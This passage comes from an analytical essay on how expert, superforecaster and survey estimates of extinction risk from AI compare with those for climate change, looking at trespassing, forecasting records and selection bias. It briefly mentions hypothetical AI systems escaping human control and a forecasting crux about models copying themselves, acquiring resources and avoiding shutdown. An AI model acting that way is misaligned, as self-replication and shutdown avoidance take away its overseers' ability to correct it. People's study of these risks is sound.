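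Keen, a fierce critic of mainstream climate economics, thinks the economists were much too optimistic. In 1991 Nordhaus classified about 87 percent of American output as hardly affected by climate change, largely because it comes from indoor work. He also left tipping points out of his formula for damage. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) describes how he justified this by citing a review by Timothy Lenton and other climate scientists, which he had misread. Lenton's team had concluded that several tipping elements could reach their critical points within this century, and Lenton confirmed to Keen that the review did not support Nordhaus's approach.

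The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University later surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. According to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*, they predicted that warming would cost roughly 10 percent of global output, far more than respondents in older surveys did. Knowing more about a neighbouring field may have brought their estimates closer to the natural scientists', though the surveys also differed in other ways.

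These groups were estimating lost output, not deaths or the chance of extinction. But their disagreement shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of expert, even for an outcome that economists measure every year. An outsider who defers to "climate experts" about the collapse of societies would get very different answers from an atmospheric physicist and an economist, neither of whom studies collapse.

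### Builders and students of a hazard

AI researchers build AI, whereas climate scientists study warming but don't design power stations or drill for oil. The two groups are therefore not close counterparts, although the premise treats them that way. The closest counterparts of AI researchers may be energy engineers, and those of climate scientists may be AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could go wrong.

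People who build something know how it works and what they are likely to build next, but they don't necessarily know what it will do to the world. A petroleum engineer can be excellent at extracting oil without understanding the carbon cycle, and few people would ask one how likely warming is to end civilisation.

The comparison with energy engineers understates how much of the danger AI researchers understand. Carbon dioxide does its damage in the atmosphere, far from the engine or furnace that released it, but if AI escapes human control, the problem will start inside the system that the researchers built. Nuclear reactor designers are perhaps a better comparison, since a reactor accident also begins inside the machine. Even so, governments that want to know how many people an accident would kill ask radiation biologists and emergency planners as well as reactor designers.

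Comparing more closely matched groups of experts could change the estimates for both risks. Nobody seems to have asked energy engineers how likely climate change is to cause extinction, so there is no equivalent estimate to compare with the AI researchers' 5 percent. Comparing climate scientists with AI safety researchers would probably still rank AI as the greater risk, because safety researchers tend to give higher estimates than other AI researchers, although people who are already worried about AI are more likely to join that field. Safety researchers also overlap with the people who build AI, because many of them build AI systems in order to study them, which climate scientists can't do with the climate.

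### Judging outside one's own field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who pass judgement on fields in which they lack competence. A well-known example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel prize in chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. In Ballantyne's account, an expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well, and Pauling had neither in medicine.

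Ballantyne uses the term "hybridized questions" for questions that need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question of whether AI or climate change could kill everyone is at least as hybridized. Ballantyne argues that experts who know they are answering such a question from a single field should reduce their confidence, unless they have a good reason not to.

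In their defence, AI researchers could claim that other fields have nothing relevant to add, but RAND's findings about pathogens and greenhouse gases make that hard to believe. They could also claim that the evidence from AI is conclusive by itself. This is more plausible if they expect superintelligence, since a system that understood biology better than any biologist might find methods that no biologist has thought of. But Ballantyne points out that conclusive evidence would normally end a debate, and informed people still disagree about this one.

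Experts could also claim that their skills carry over to other subjects. In an experiment Ballantyne discusses, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Their skills carried over because the new task closely resembled the old one. Other studies find that skills often fail to transfer between dissimilar subjects, and an expert new to a field has no track record there to show that their skills transferred. Skill at training neural networks may help someone understand how AI would plan an attack, but it probably wouldn't help them understand how an isolated village would survive one.

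The same applies to climate scientists who dismiss extinction, such as Adam Schlosser, whose judgement covered farming, politics and human adaptation as well as climate.

Accusing every AI researcher who answered the survey of trespassing would be harsh, though, because Ballantyne criticises confident opinions, and a person can answer "5 percent" while feeling very unsure. An outsider would make a greater mistake by treating that answer as the verdict of a field that had studied the question.

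Ballantyne suggests that experts can avoid trespassing by making narrower or conditional claims. A climate scientist could estimate the warming that would follow from a given path of emissions, and an AI researcher could estimate the chance that AI reaches a given capability by 2040. Lenton's review of tipping points used a survey in which scientists were encouraged to stay within their own areas of expertise. It went to 193 scientists, and 52 replied. Researchers could survey extinction risk in the same way, by asking each discipline about its own step and then multiplying the answers. They would still need people who could judge how the steps affect one another.

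Ballantyne also suggests collaboration, in which a colleague from the other field checks the answer. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, likewise argue that people can be justified in judging outside their field if they have relevant skills and a good sense of whom to defer to and how. The blog essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* is more sceptical of the whole idea. It raises the issue of who gets to assign a question to one group of experts, and argues that Ballantyne ignores the benefits outsiders can bring.

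No traditional discipline has a strong claim to the study of human extinction, so generalists who study it can reply that they are not trespassing on another field. The Existential Risk Observatory introduced its criticism of RAND by calling the subject "precisely our expertise". Ballantyne's definitions allow for such expertise, since a field needs only a set of questions, and experts don't need firm answers to all of them.

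Generalists can also apply one method to several hazards. In an earlier report for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) assessed AI, rapid climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts together. This avoids comparing judgments made by professions with different habits.

But generalists' broad view isn't always reliable. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports that four RAND experts split evenly over whether AI threatens humanity's future. One of the two who doubted it cited humanity's long record of resilience. One of the two who saw a threat stressed that AI could ruin the future without killing everyone. Generalists also depend on specialists for most of their facts and can misread them, as Nordhaus misread Lenton.

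If generalists are the best available authorities on extinction, the third premise has to change. An outsider would defer to them about both AI and warming, rather than to AI researchers about AI and climate scientists about warming. Ord's estimates would then count for more than the AI survey, and specialists would mainly correct the generalists' account of individual steps.

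## How experts' forecasts compare with those of trained forecasters

Since no discipline is clearly the authority on human extinction, general forecasting skill might matter more than knowledge of AI or the climate. Superforecasters have shown that skill on short-term questions, often outside their own fields. In 2022, researchers asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about extinction, and the superforecasters gave much lower probabilities.

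### When experience makes judgement reliable

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of confident people. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and the person must learn those cues through long practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, because burning buildings behave in broadly similar ways and a bad decision soon becomes obvious. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't, so feeling confident doesn't make their intuition reliable.

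Nobody can learn to forecast human extinction from experience. It has never happened, so its warning signs are unknown, and no one would survive to learn from a correct forecast. AI researchers quickly find out whether a new training method works, and climate modellers can compare their projections with each year's temperatures. This feedback improves their judgement about AI systems and temperatures, but not about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe.

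Superforecasters have had plenty of feedback, but on questions unlike whether humanity will be extinct by 2100. Much of the evidence for their skill comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. Extinction by 2100 concerns the distant future, and most forecasters put its probability well below 10 percent.

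Older long-range forecasts can't fill this gap. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters rarely gave their confidence as a number, and that there was usually no simple baseline for judging how hard a forecast had been.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of the AI researcher surveys, discusses whether AI experts can be expected to foresee AI progress. It cites a long study of political experts whose predictions were worse than crude extrapolation, but it also gives two reasons for optimism: long-run technological progress is often surprisingly regular, and combining many forecasts usually makes them more accurate. Both are good reasons to take forecasts of AI's abilities seriously. Extinction, however, has no trend to extrapolate, and combining forecasts does not remove errors that the forecasters share.

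### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and forecast again. In the last stage, teams could read another team's summary of its arguments before giving their final answers.

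The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and scored higher the closer they came. This encourages people to think carefully about how others see a question, but it can also reward mistakes that they share. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

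The totals in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
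|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe or extinction from climate change | Not asked | Not asked |

In the AI rows, "experts" means only the AI experts, 29 of whom answered the extinction question. Their median forecast was about eight times the superforecasters'. In an interview, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, gave the AI figures as 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters, but those are the totals for all causes.

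The superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear war differently depending on the outcome. They thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4 percent versus 2.13 percent), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38 percent versus 0.074 percent).

Doubters argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others replied that AI might have many possible weapons, including some that don't exist yet, and might need to succeed only once.

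Participants also disagreed about how soon very advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to forecast extinction risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction from AI in the main tournament. The AI experts' median was 6 percent, compared with 2 percent in the main tournament. Hadshar interprets the superforecasters' figures as a more than fourfold increase in their estimate.

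A change in wording may explain much of the increase. The later question asked about "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. The medians of 1 and 6 percent match the two groups' earlier medians for extinction from any cause, so some participants may have repeated their estimates of total extinction risk.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts (those with better "reciprocal scores") tended to give lower risks. The fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, just five people, gave a median 0.24 percent chance of extinction from AI. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community that has often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight.

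### The missing question about climate change

The tournament's organisers did not ask participants for the probability of catastrophe or extinction from climate change. If they had, the same people would have estimated the risks from both AI and climate change, for the same date and in the same format, which could have made the comparison much fairer.

The tournament report, as quoted by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two reasons for not asking about climate catastrophe or extinction. Climate change would act too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and climate experts in pilot interviews said they would give extinction "an extremely low probability". The first reason explains why there was no question about catastrophe, but not why there was none about extinction, which had no five-year limit. The organizers seem to have left that question out because the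 experts thought they already knew the answer.

In the pilot interviews, climate experts who were asked about extinction dismissed it, which supports the argument's second premise. But "extremely low" is no more precise than Adam Schlosser's "very low, if not zero". The tournament also isn't an independent check on the climate experts, because the organisers relied on those experts' opinion when choosing the questions.

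The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards add up to about 0.47 percent, while their median for extinction from all causes was 1 percent. The difference of about half a percentage point is not an estimate of the risk from climate change, because the medians of separate questions don't have to add up to the median of the total, and the pathogen figures come from a later survey.

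In a separate exercise in 2022, superforecasters collectively gave a 1 percent chance that climate change would be a necessary, but not necessarily sufficient, cause of human extinction by 2100, which is higher than the tournament's 0.38 percent for AI. An outsider who deferred to superforecasters and simply compared these two numbers would rank climate change as the greater extinction risk.

The two questions are too different for that comparison to be fair. The climate question would count extinction from a nuclear war that would not have happened without warming. The AI question was whether AI would cause extinction, which suggests a more direct role. Most of the superforecasters in the climate exercise also said they could not see how everyone would die, which is hard to reconcile with a collective estimate as high as 1 percent. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction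 from all causes at 1 percent too. If both estimates were right, warming would have to contribute to practically every way humanity might die out this century.

Using superforecasters instead of AI researchers therefore lowers the estimate of extinction risk from AI but doesn't provide a comparable estimate for climate change. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI is still 38 times the 1 in 10,000 that 80,000 Hours gives for extinction from climate change, but that comparison again uses estimates from different people.

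### Why months of discussion changed few minds

The organisers hoped that each group would learn from the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing good arguments. They suggest that people look mainly for evidence that confirms their opinions when results are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

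The first finding can be explained without bias, since someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away should estimate a high long-term risk and a low short-term one. The second finding is better evidence of bias, though people can misjudge what others believe and still be right about AI.

Some participants blamed the tournament itself. One recalled on Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. Another, commenting on the institute's announcement, said replies often took more than a week, by which time the details of the original forecast had faded from memory.

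In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al.) describes the project. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about the risk by 2100.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand one another's arguments. He says the concerned group's initial estimate was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent. The published results of 20 and 0.12 percent are hardly closer. The best crux was expected to close only about one percentage point of the original gap.

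One crux was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance. They said that if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, which would still be far below the concerned group's estimate.

The two sides agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by then. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Such outcomes included extinction, as well as the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics therefore thought disaster was much less likely by 2100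 than over the longer period. The AI survey's best-known question had no time limit, so even people who expect no disaster by 2100 could reasonably have given a high estimate.

Karger attributes the dispute more to different long-term expectations and beliefs about how fragile the world is than to poor discussion or short-term disagreements. The 2022 results fit this explanation because participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear war.

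This correlation is a problem for any ranking that takes the AI figure from one group and the climate figure from another. Suppose people in one group generally think the world is fragile and give every hazard ten times the probability the other group does. AI could then appear ten times as dangerous as climate change even if everyone in both groups thought the two were equally dangerous. Asking each person about both hazards would largely remove this effect.

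### What the first results show

In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?*, the organisers score the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The forecasts dated from October 2022 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

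| Test of AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad, the experts gave nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters to what happened. On their own, these four results would give an outsider good reason to trust experts more than superforecasters about AI progress. But the tests are related, and AI passed all of them sooner than expected, so they count as closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

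Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected faster progress in every technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

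Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extrapolating current trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still didn't clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

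The organisers also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. They found no significant relationship, and all the correlations were close to zero. So these results don't make either the experts' 3 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent more credible. The superforecasters' record in the tournament was no better than the experts', so a better record is not a reason to defer to them in this case.

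### Experts' forecasts in 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate changes of mind from noise.

Superforecasters no longer seem more doubtful than experts about AI progress. In an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 since the previous summer, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by more. The superforecasters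 also forecast that AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

The next survey ran from 19 May to 10 June and asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results. Experts estimated the risk from AI under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

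| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. The institute calculated the share of each expert's total that came from AI, and the median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress. Whether AI outranks all other dangers combined therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves over the next few years.

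Even the 10 percent for rapid progress is below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming a speed. The panel has different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The newer figures describe global catastrophes, most of which would leave billions of people alive, so they can't be used as the missing estimate of extinction risk. Like the 2022 tournament, the survey used a five-year limit that would exclude most deaths from gradual warming.

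The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 percent chance, compared with the experts' 62 percent, that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The much lower extinction estimates they gave in 2022 therefore don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

### Forecasting records on warming and AI progress

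Climate scientists have a good record of predicting warming. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten matched, and 14 did once the team corrected for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The modellers predicted how the climate would respond to a given influence better than they predicted what people would do.

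This is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The physics of warming doesn't change, and modellers can test their work against more than a century of temperature records. Economies and politics are much less regular. The IPCC authors whom Wynes and colleagues surveyed gave dates for net zero that didn't fit their own forecasts of warming, so expertise in climate science doesn't guarantee good forecasts of economics and politics.

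AI researchers' record on timelines is shorter and less reassuring. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates. This slightly overstates the consistency, because the median in one older survey was already 2040, seven years earlier than the 2023 median, though that survey used a less demanding definition. Still, repeated revisions in one direction would be a bad sign, because if forecasters made full use of the available evidence, nobody could predict whether their next revision would be earlier or later.

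One-year forecasts have been more accurate. The research group Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best AI scored 40.7 percent. They overestimated the top score on one programming test and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

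The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside such tests. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did. Three quarters of these forecasters saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Their good record on test scores shows that people worried about AI can forecast its progress well, but not that their worries are correct.

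Neither field's forecasting record covers the later steps towards extinction. Climate models have been accurate over roughly the first degree of warming, but a world hot enough to threaten everyone would be far outside that range. Likewise, a correct forecast of an AI system's mathematics score is little evidence of whether people would lose control of it. A good record on the first step can still justify confidence that the hottest climate scenarios are unlikely. Faster AI progress than expected is a reason to think dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, but estimates of the probability that such abilities would lead to everyone's death remain untested.

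Avoiding extinction from AI until 2100 would provide little evidence about which group's estimate is more accurate. The chance of that outcome is 97 percent if the AI experts are right and 99.62 percent if the superforecasters are, so it would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.03.

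## Who enters each field and who answers the questions

Outsiders can't use a forecasting record to tell which group is right about extinction, so it matters more whether the experts they hear from are typical of their fields. The argument's fourth premise is that no bias differs enough between the two fields to reverse the ranking. One possible bias is a selection effect, in which the people heard from differ systematically from the people they are supposed to represent. It can arise when people choose a field, when someone decides whom to ask, and when the people asked decide whether to answer.

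### How a filter can produce agreement

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that people who have studied an unusual claim closely will tend to believe it, even if the case for it is weak. One of his examples is the claim that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent. Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the core of the argument in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

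People who come across such a claim hear a first round of arguments and judge how compelling they are. Trammell treats this judgement as the arguments' true strength plus a random error that averages zero. Those who find the arguments too weak drop out. The others raise objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to go on. After a few rounds, most of the people left are believers, but only because those who weren't persuaded by the early arguments never heard the later ones. If people chosen at random had to hear the whole case, most would remain unconvinced.

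In an invented example, the case for a claim has five steps, each step convinces 80 percent of the people who hear it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, 410 hear the fifth and 328 accept it. The people who believe the claim are 80 percent of those who heard the whole case, but only 33 percent of the original 1,000.

The believers would also feel very secure. The 672 sceptics left at different steps, 200 at the first and 82 at the last, but 80 percent of the people who considered each step found it convincing. Believers could therefore say of any sceptic that most people who knew the argument he or she rejected thought the sceptic was mistaken. This would be so whether the claim was true or false.

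The case for extinction from AI is a long chain of steps, so the filter could affect it strongly. It should affect AI safety researchers and generalists who study existential risk the most, because many of them chose their work after finding the early arguments convincing. It should affect AI researchers as a whole much less, because most of them took up the subject for other reasons and have not followed the arguments very far. Trammell's argument is therefore a better reason to discount the high estimates of specialists than the general survey's median of 5 percent.

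This creates a dilemma for outsiders, because the people who know most about losing control of AI are also the people the filter affects most. Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Trammell's filter could explain this, since people who found the first arguments weak had little reason to learn more. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, whose members had already chosen to spend time on the subject. The safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics.

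One reader of the forum post, Raemon, replied that the quality of the critics' objections is evidence too. Raemon had become more worried about AI over four years, partly because the critics' replies didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that poor objections are some evidence, but thought the filter was so strong and so hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence. A further difficulty is that someone who judges the critics' replies to be poor has usually already passed through the filter.

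Another writer quoted in the discussion suggested that a weak early step can even help a belief survive, by driving away the people most likely to refute the later steps. The writer compared this to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible opening message screens out all but the most credulous people.

None of this shows that the specialists are wrong, since a small group with unusual views may have understood something that others have missed. But the filter makes it hard to tell such a group from one that has fooled itself. The best test would be to assign people at random to hear the whole case. Field's experiment with short readings was a very small version of this.

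### People who fear AI may not build it

Selection could also make AI researchers less worried as a group, because someone who believes that AI may well end humanity has a strong reason to choose another career. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career selection as a possible reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. The 2023 survey would also have missed researchers who had already left the field in alarm, because Grace's team invited only people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022.

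There is little direct evidence of this effect. In Field's survey, 36 percent of industry respondents wanted to develop more powerful AI as fast as possible, compared with 23 percent of academics. Three quarters of the safety researchers wanted human-level AI "eventually, but not soon". One would expect these differences if worried people avoided building AI. But the survey included only 18 industry respondents and 10 safety researchers, and people's views may have changed after they took their jobs.

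The larger survey gives a reason to doubt that the effect is strong. If fear kept many people from building AI, it should most affect who works at AI companies. Yet Grace and colleagues report that researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Some people also join the field out of fear, hoping to make AI safer. If avoidance has any effect, it probably lowers the survey's median, but nobody has measured by how much.

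Climate science has no exact counterpart, because people who fear climate change might avoid working for an oil company but have no similar reason to avoid studying the atmosphere. Worry about warming probably attracts students to climate science, which would raise the field's estimates of how much harm warming will do.

If that is right, scientists who dismiss the risk of extinction, such as Adam Schlosser, reached that view in a field that tends to attract worried people. This makes their reassurance somewhat more credible. The effect is probably modest, because people can enter climate science expecting floods, droughts and heatwaves without thinking that warming might kill everyone, and others enter it because they enjoy physics or fieldwork.

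### How the estimate depends on who is asked

Three recent surveys of different groups show how much estimates of AI risk depend on who gives them. Respondents in all three estimated the risk of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

| Group | How people came to be in it | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Had published at a leading AI venue | None | 5% |
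| Attendees of an existential-risk summit, February 2026 | Worked on existential risk or AI safety | 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | Chose to attend a talk about extinction from AI | None | In the 40–60% band |

The summit was for leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a mean of 34 percent. Their lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median in the general survey. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated work. People who consider the risk negligible rarely choose a career preventing it. Both the 5 percent and the 25 percent combine extinction with disempowerment, and one attendee put extinction alone below 10 percent.

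The speaker at Harvard was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. Their mean estimate was 50.5 percent before Soares spoke and 56.9 percent afterwards, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. Hearing the case for extinction raised the audience's mean by about 6 percentage points, but that mean was already 34 points above the researchers' before the talk.

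Self-selection can't explain the whole 34-point gap. Respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and more than two years of rapid AI progress separated the two surveys. Another question on the same form gives a closer comparison, because pollsters had put the same statement to other groups. The statement was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of American voters in 2023 and only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

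*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the talk, audience members who had heard little about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who knew it well. Although their prior knowledge differed, most of them had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament also partly selected themselves. The organisers recruited through existential-risk organisations, university departments, research labs and online advertisements, then screened the applicants. Participants had to be willing to spend months discussing how humanity might end. This self-selection probably raised the experts' estimates, though their median for extinction from AI was only 3 percent.

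IPCC authors are chosen more formally. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership selects among the nominees for expertise and a balance of regions and genders. The work is unpaid and takes years, which probably attracts scientists who think climate change matters a great deal, but governments may prefer to nominate people known for caution. It is hard to say which influence is stronger, and neither has much to do with a scientist's opinion about extinction.

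The climate scientists who write about extinction are much less typical of their field. Luke Kemp, who led the "Climate Endgame" team, specialises in catastrophic risk, and his co-authors shared his concern about the worst cases. Treating them as representative of climate science would be like treating the summit's attendees as representative of AI research.

The general AI survey has a major advantage over the other sources on AI because its organisers invited people based on where they had published, which has no direct connection to their views on extinction. The choice of venues can still matter. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers there may well be less concerned about extinction and more concerned about present harms. But those conferences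 are small compared with the six venues on the list, which yielded about 20,000 authors' email addresses, so adding them would hardly have changed the median.

### Who answered the AI survey

Grace's team emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 didn't work. They received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent of the 18,459 people they could have reached. That is a fairly normal rate for such a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the same analysis predicts a rate of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan's team had a response rate of 4 percent.

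A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who decline hold different views from those who answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and decided not to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that he would prefer a careful analysis of each risk. If many researchers with similar views also declined, the survey's median is too high.

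Other people's reasons are harder to interpret. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the respondents were disproportionately junior. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because he thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. The results include his answers, so at least one critic of the survey is represented in them.

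Mitchell's suspicion has some support. Grace's team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 61 percent for people working in industry, 66 percent for women and 84 percent for people in Asia. In their research on expert surveys, Steinert and Ruggeri (2020) also found that highly cited and female experts were less likely to respond.

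These differences don't all shift the result in the same direction. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, twice the overall figure, so a sample with a representative share of them would show slightly more concern. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. The shortage of industry researchers probably matters little, because their median matched that of academics. The team reports no separate median on extinction by citation count, but found that most of the characteristics it checked had little influence on respondents' views of AI's overall impact.

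### How different the non-respondents would have to be

Simple arithmetic shows how large a non-response bias would have to be to change the main result. Suppose that 30 percent of respondents put the risk at 1 percent or less. The whole field's median would be 1 percent or lower only if at least half of all the researchers invited held that view. Let *x* be the share of non-respondents who would have to hold it:

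0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × *x* = 0.50, so *x* ≈ 0.54.

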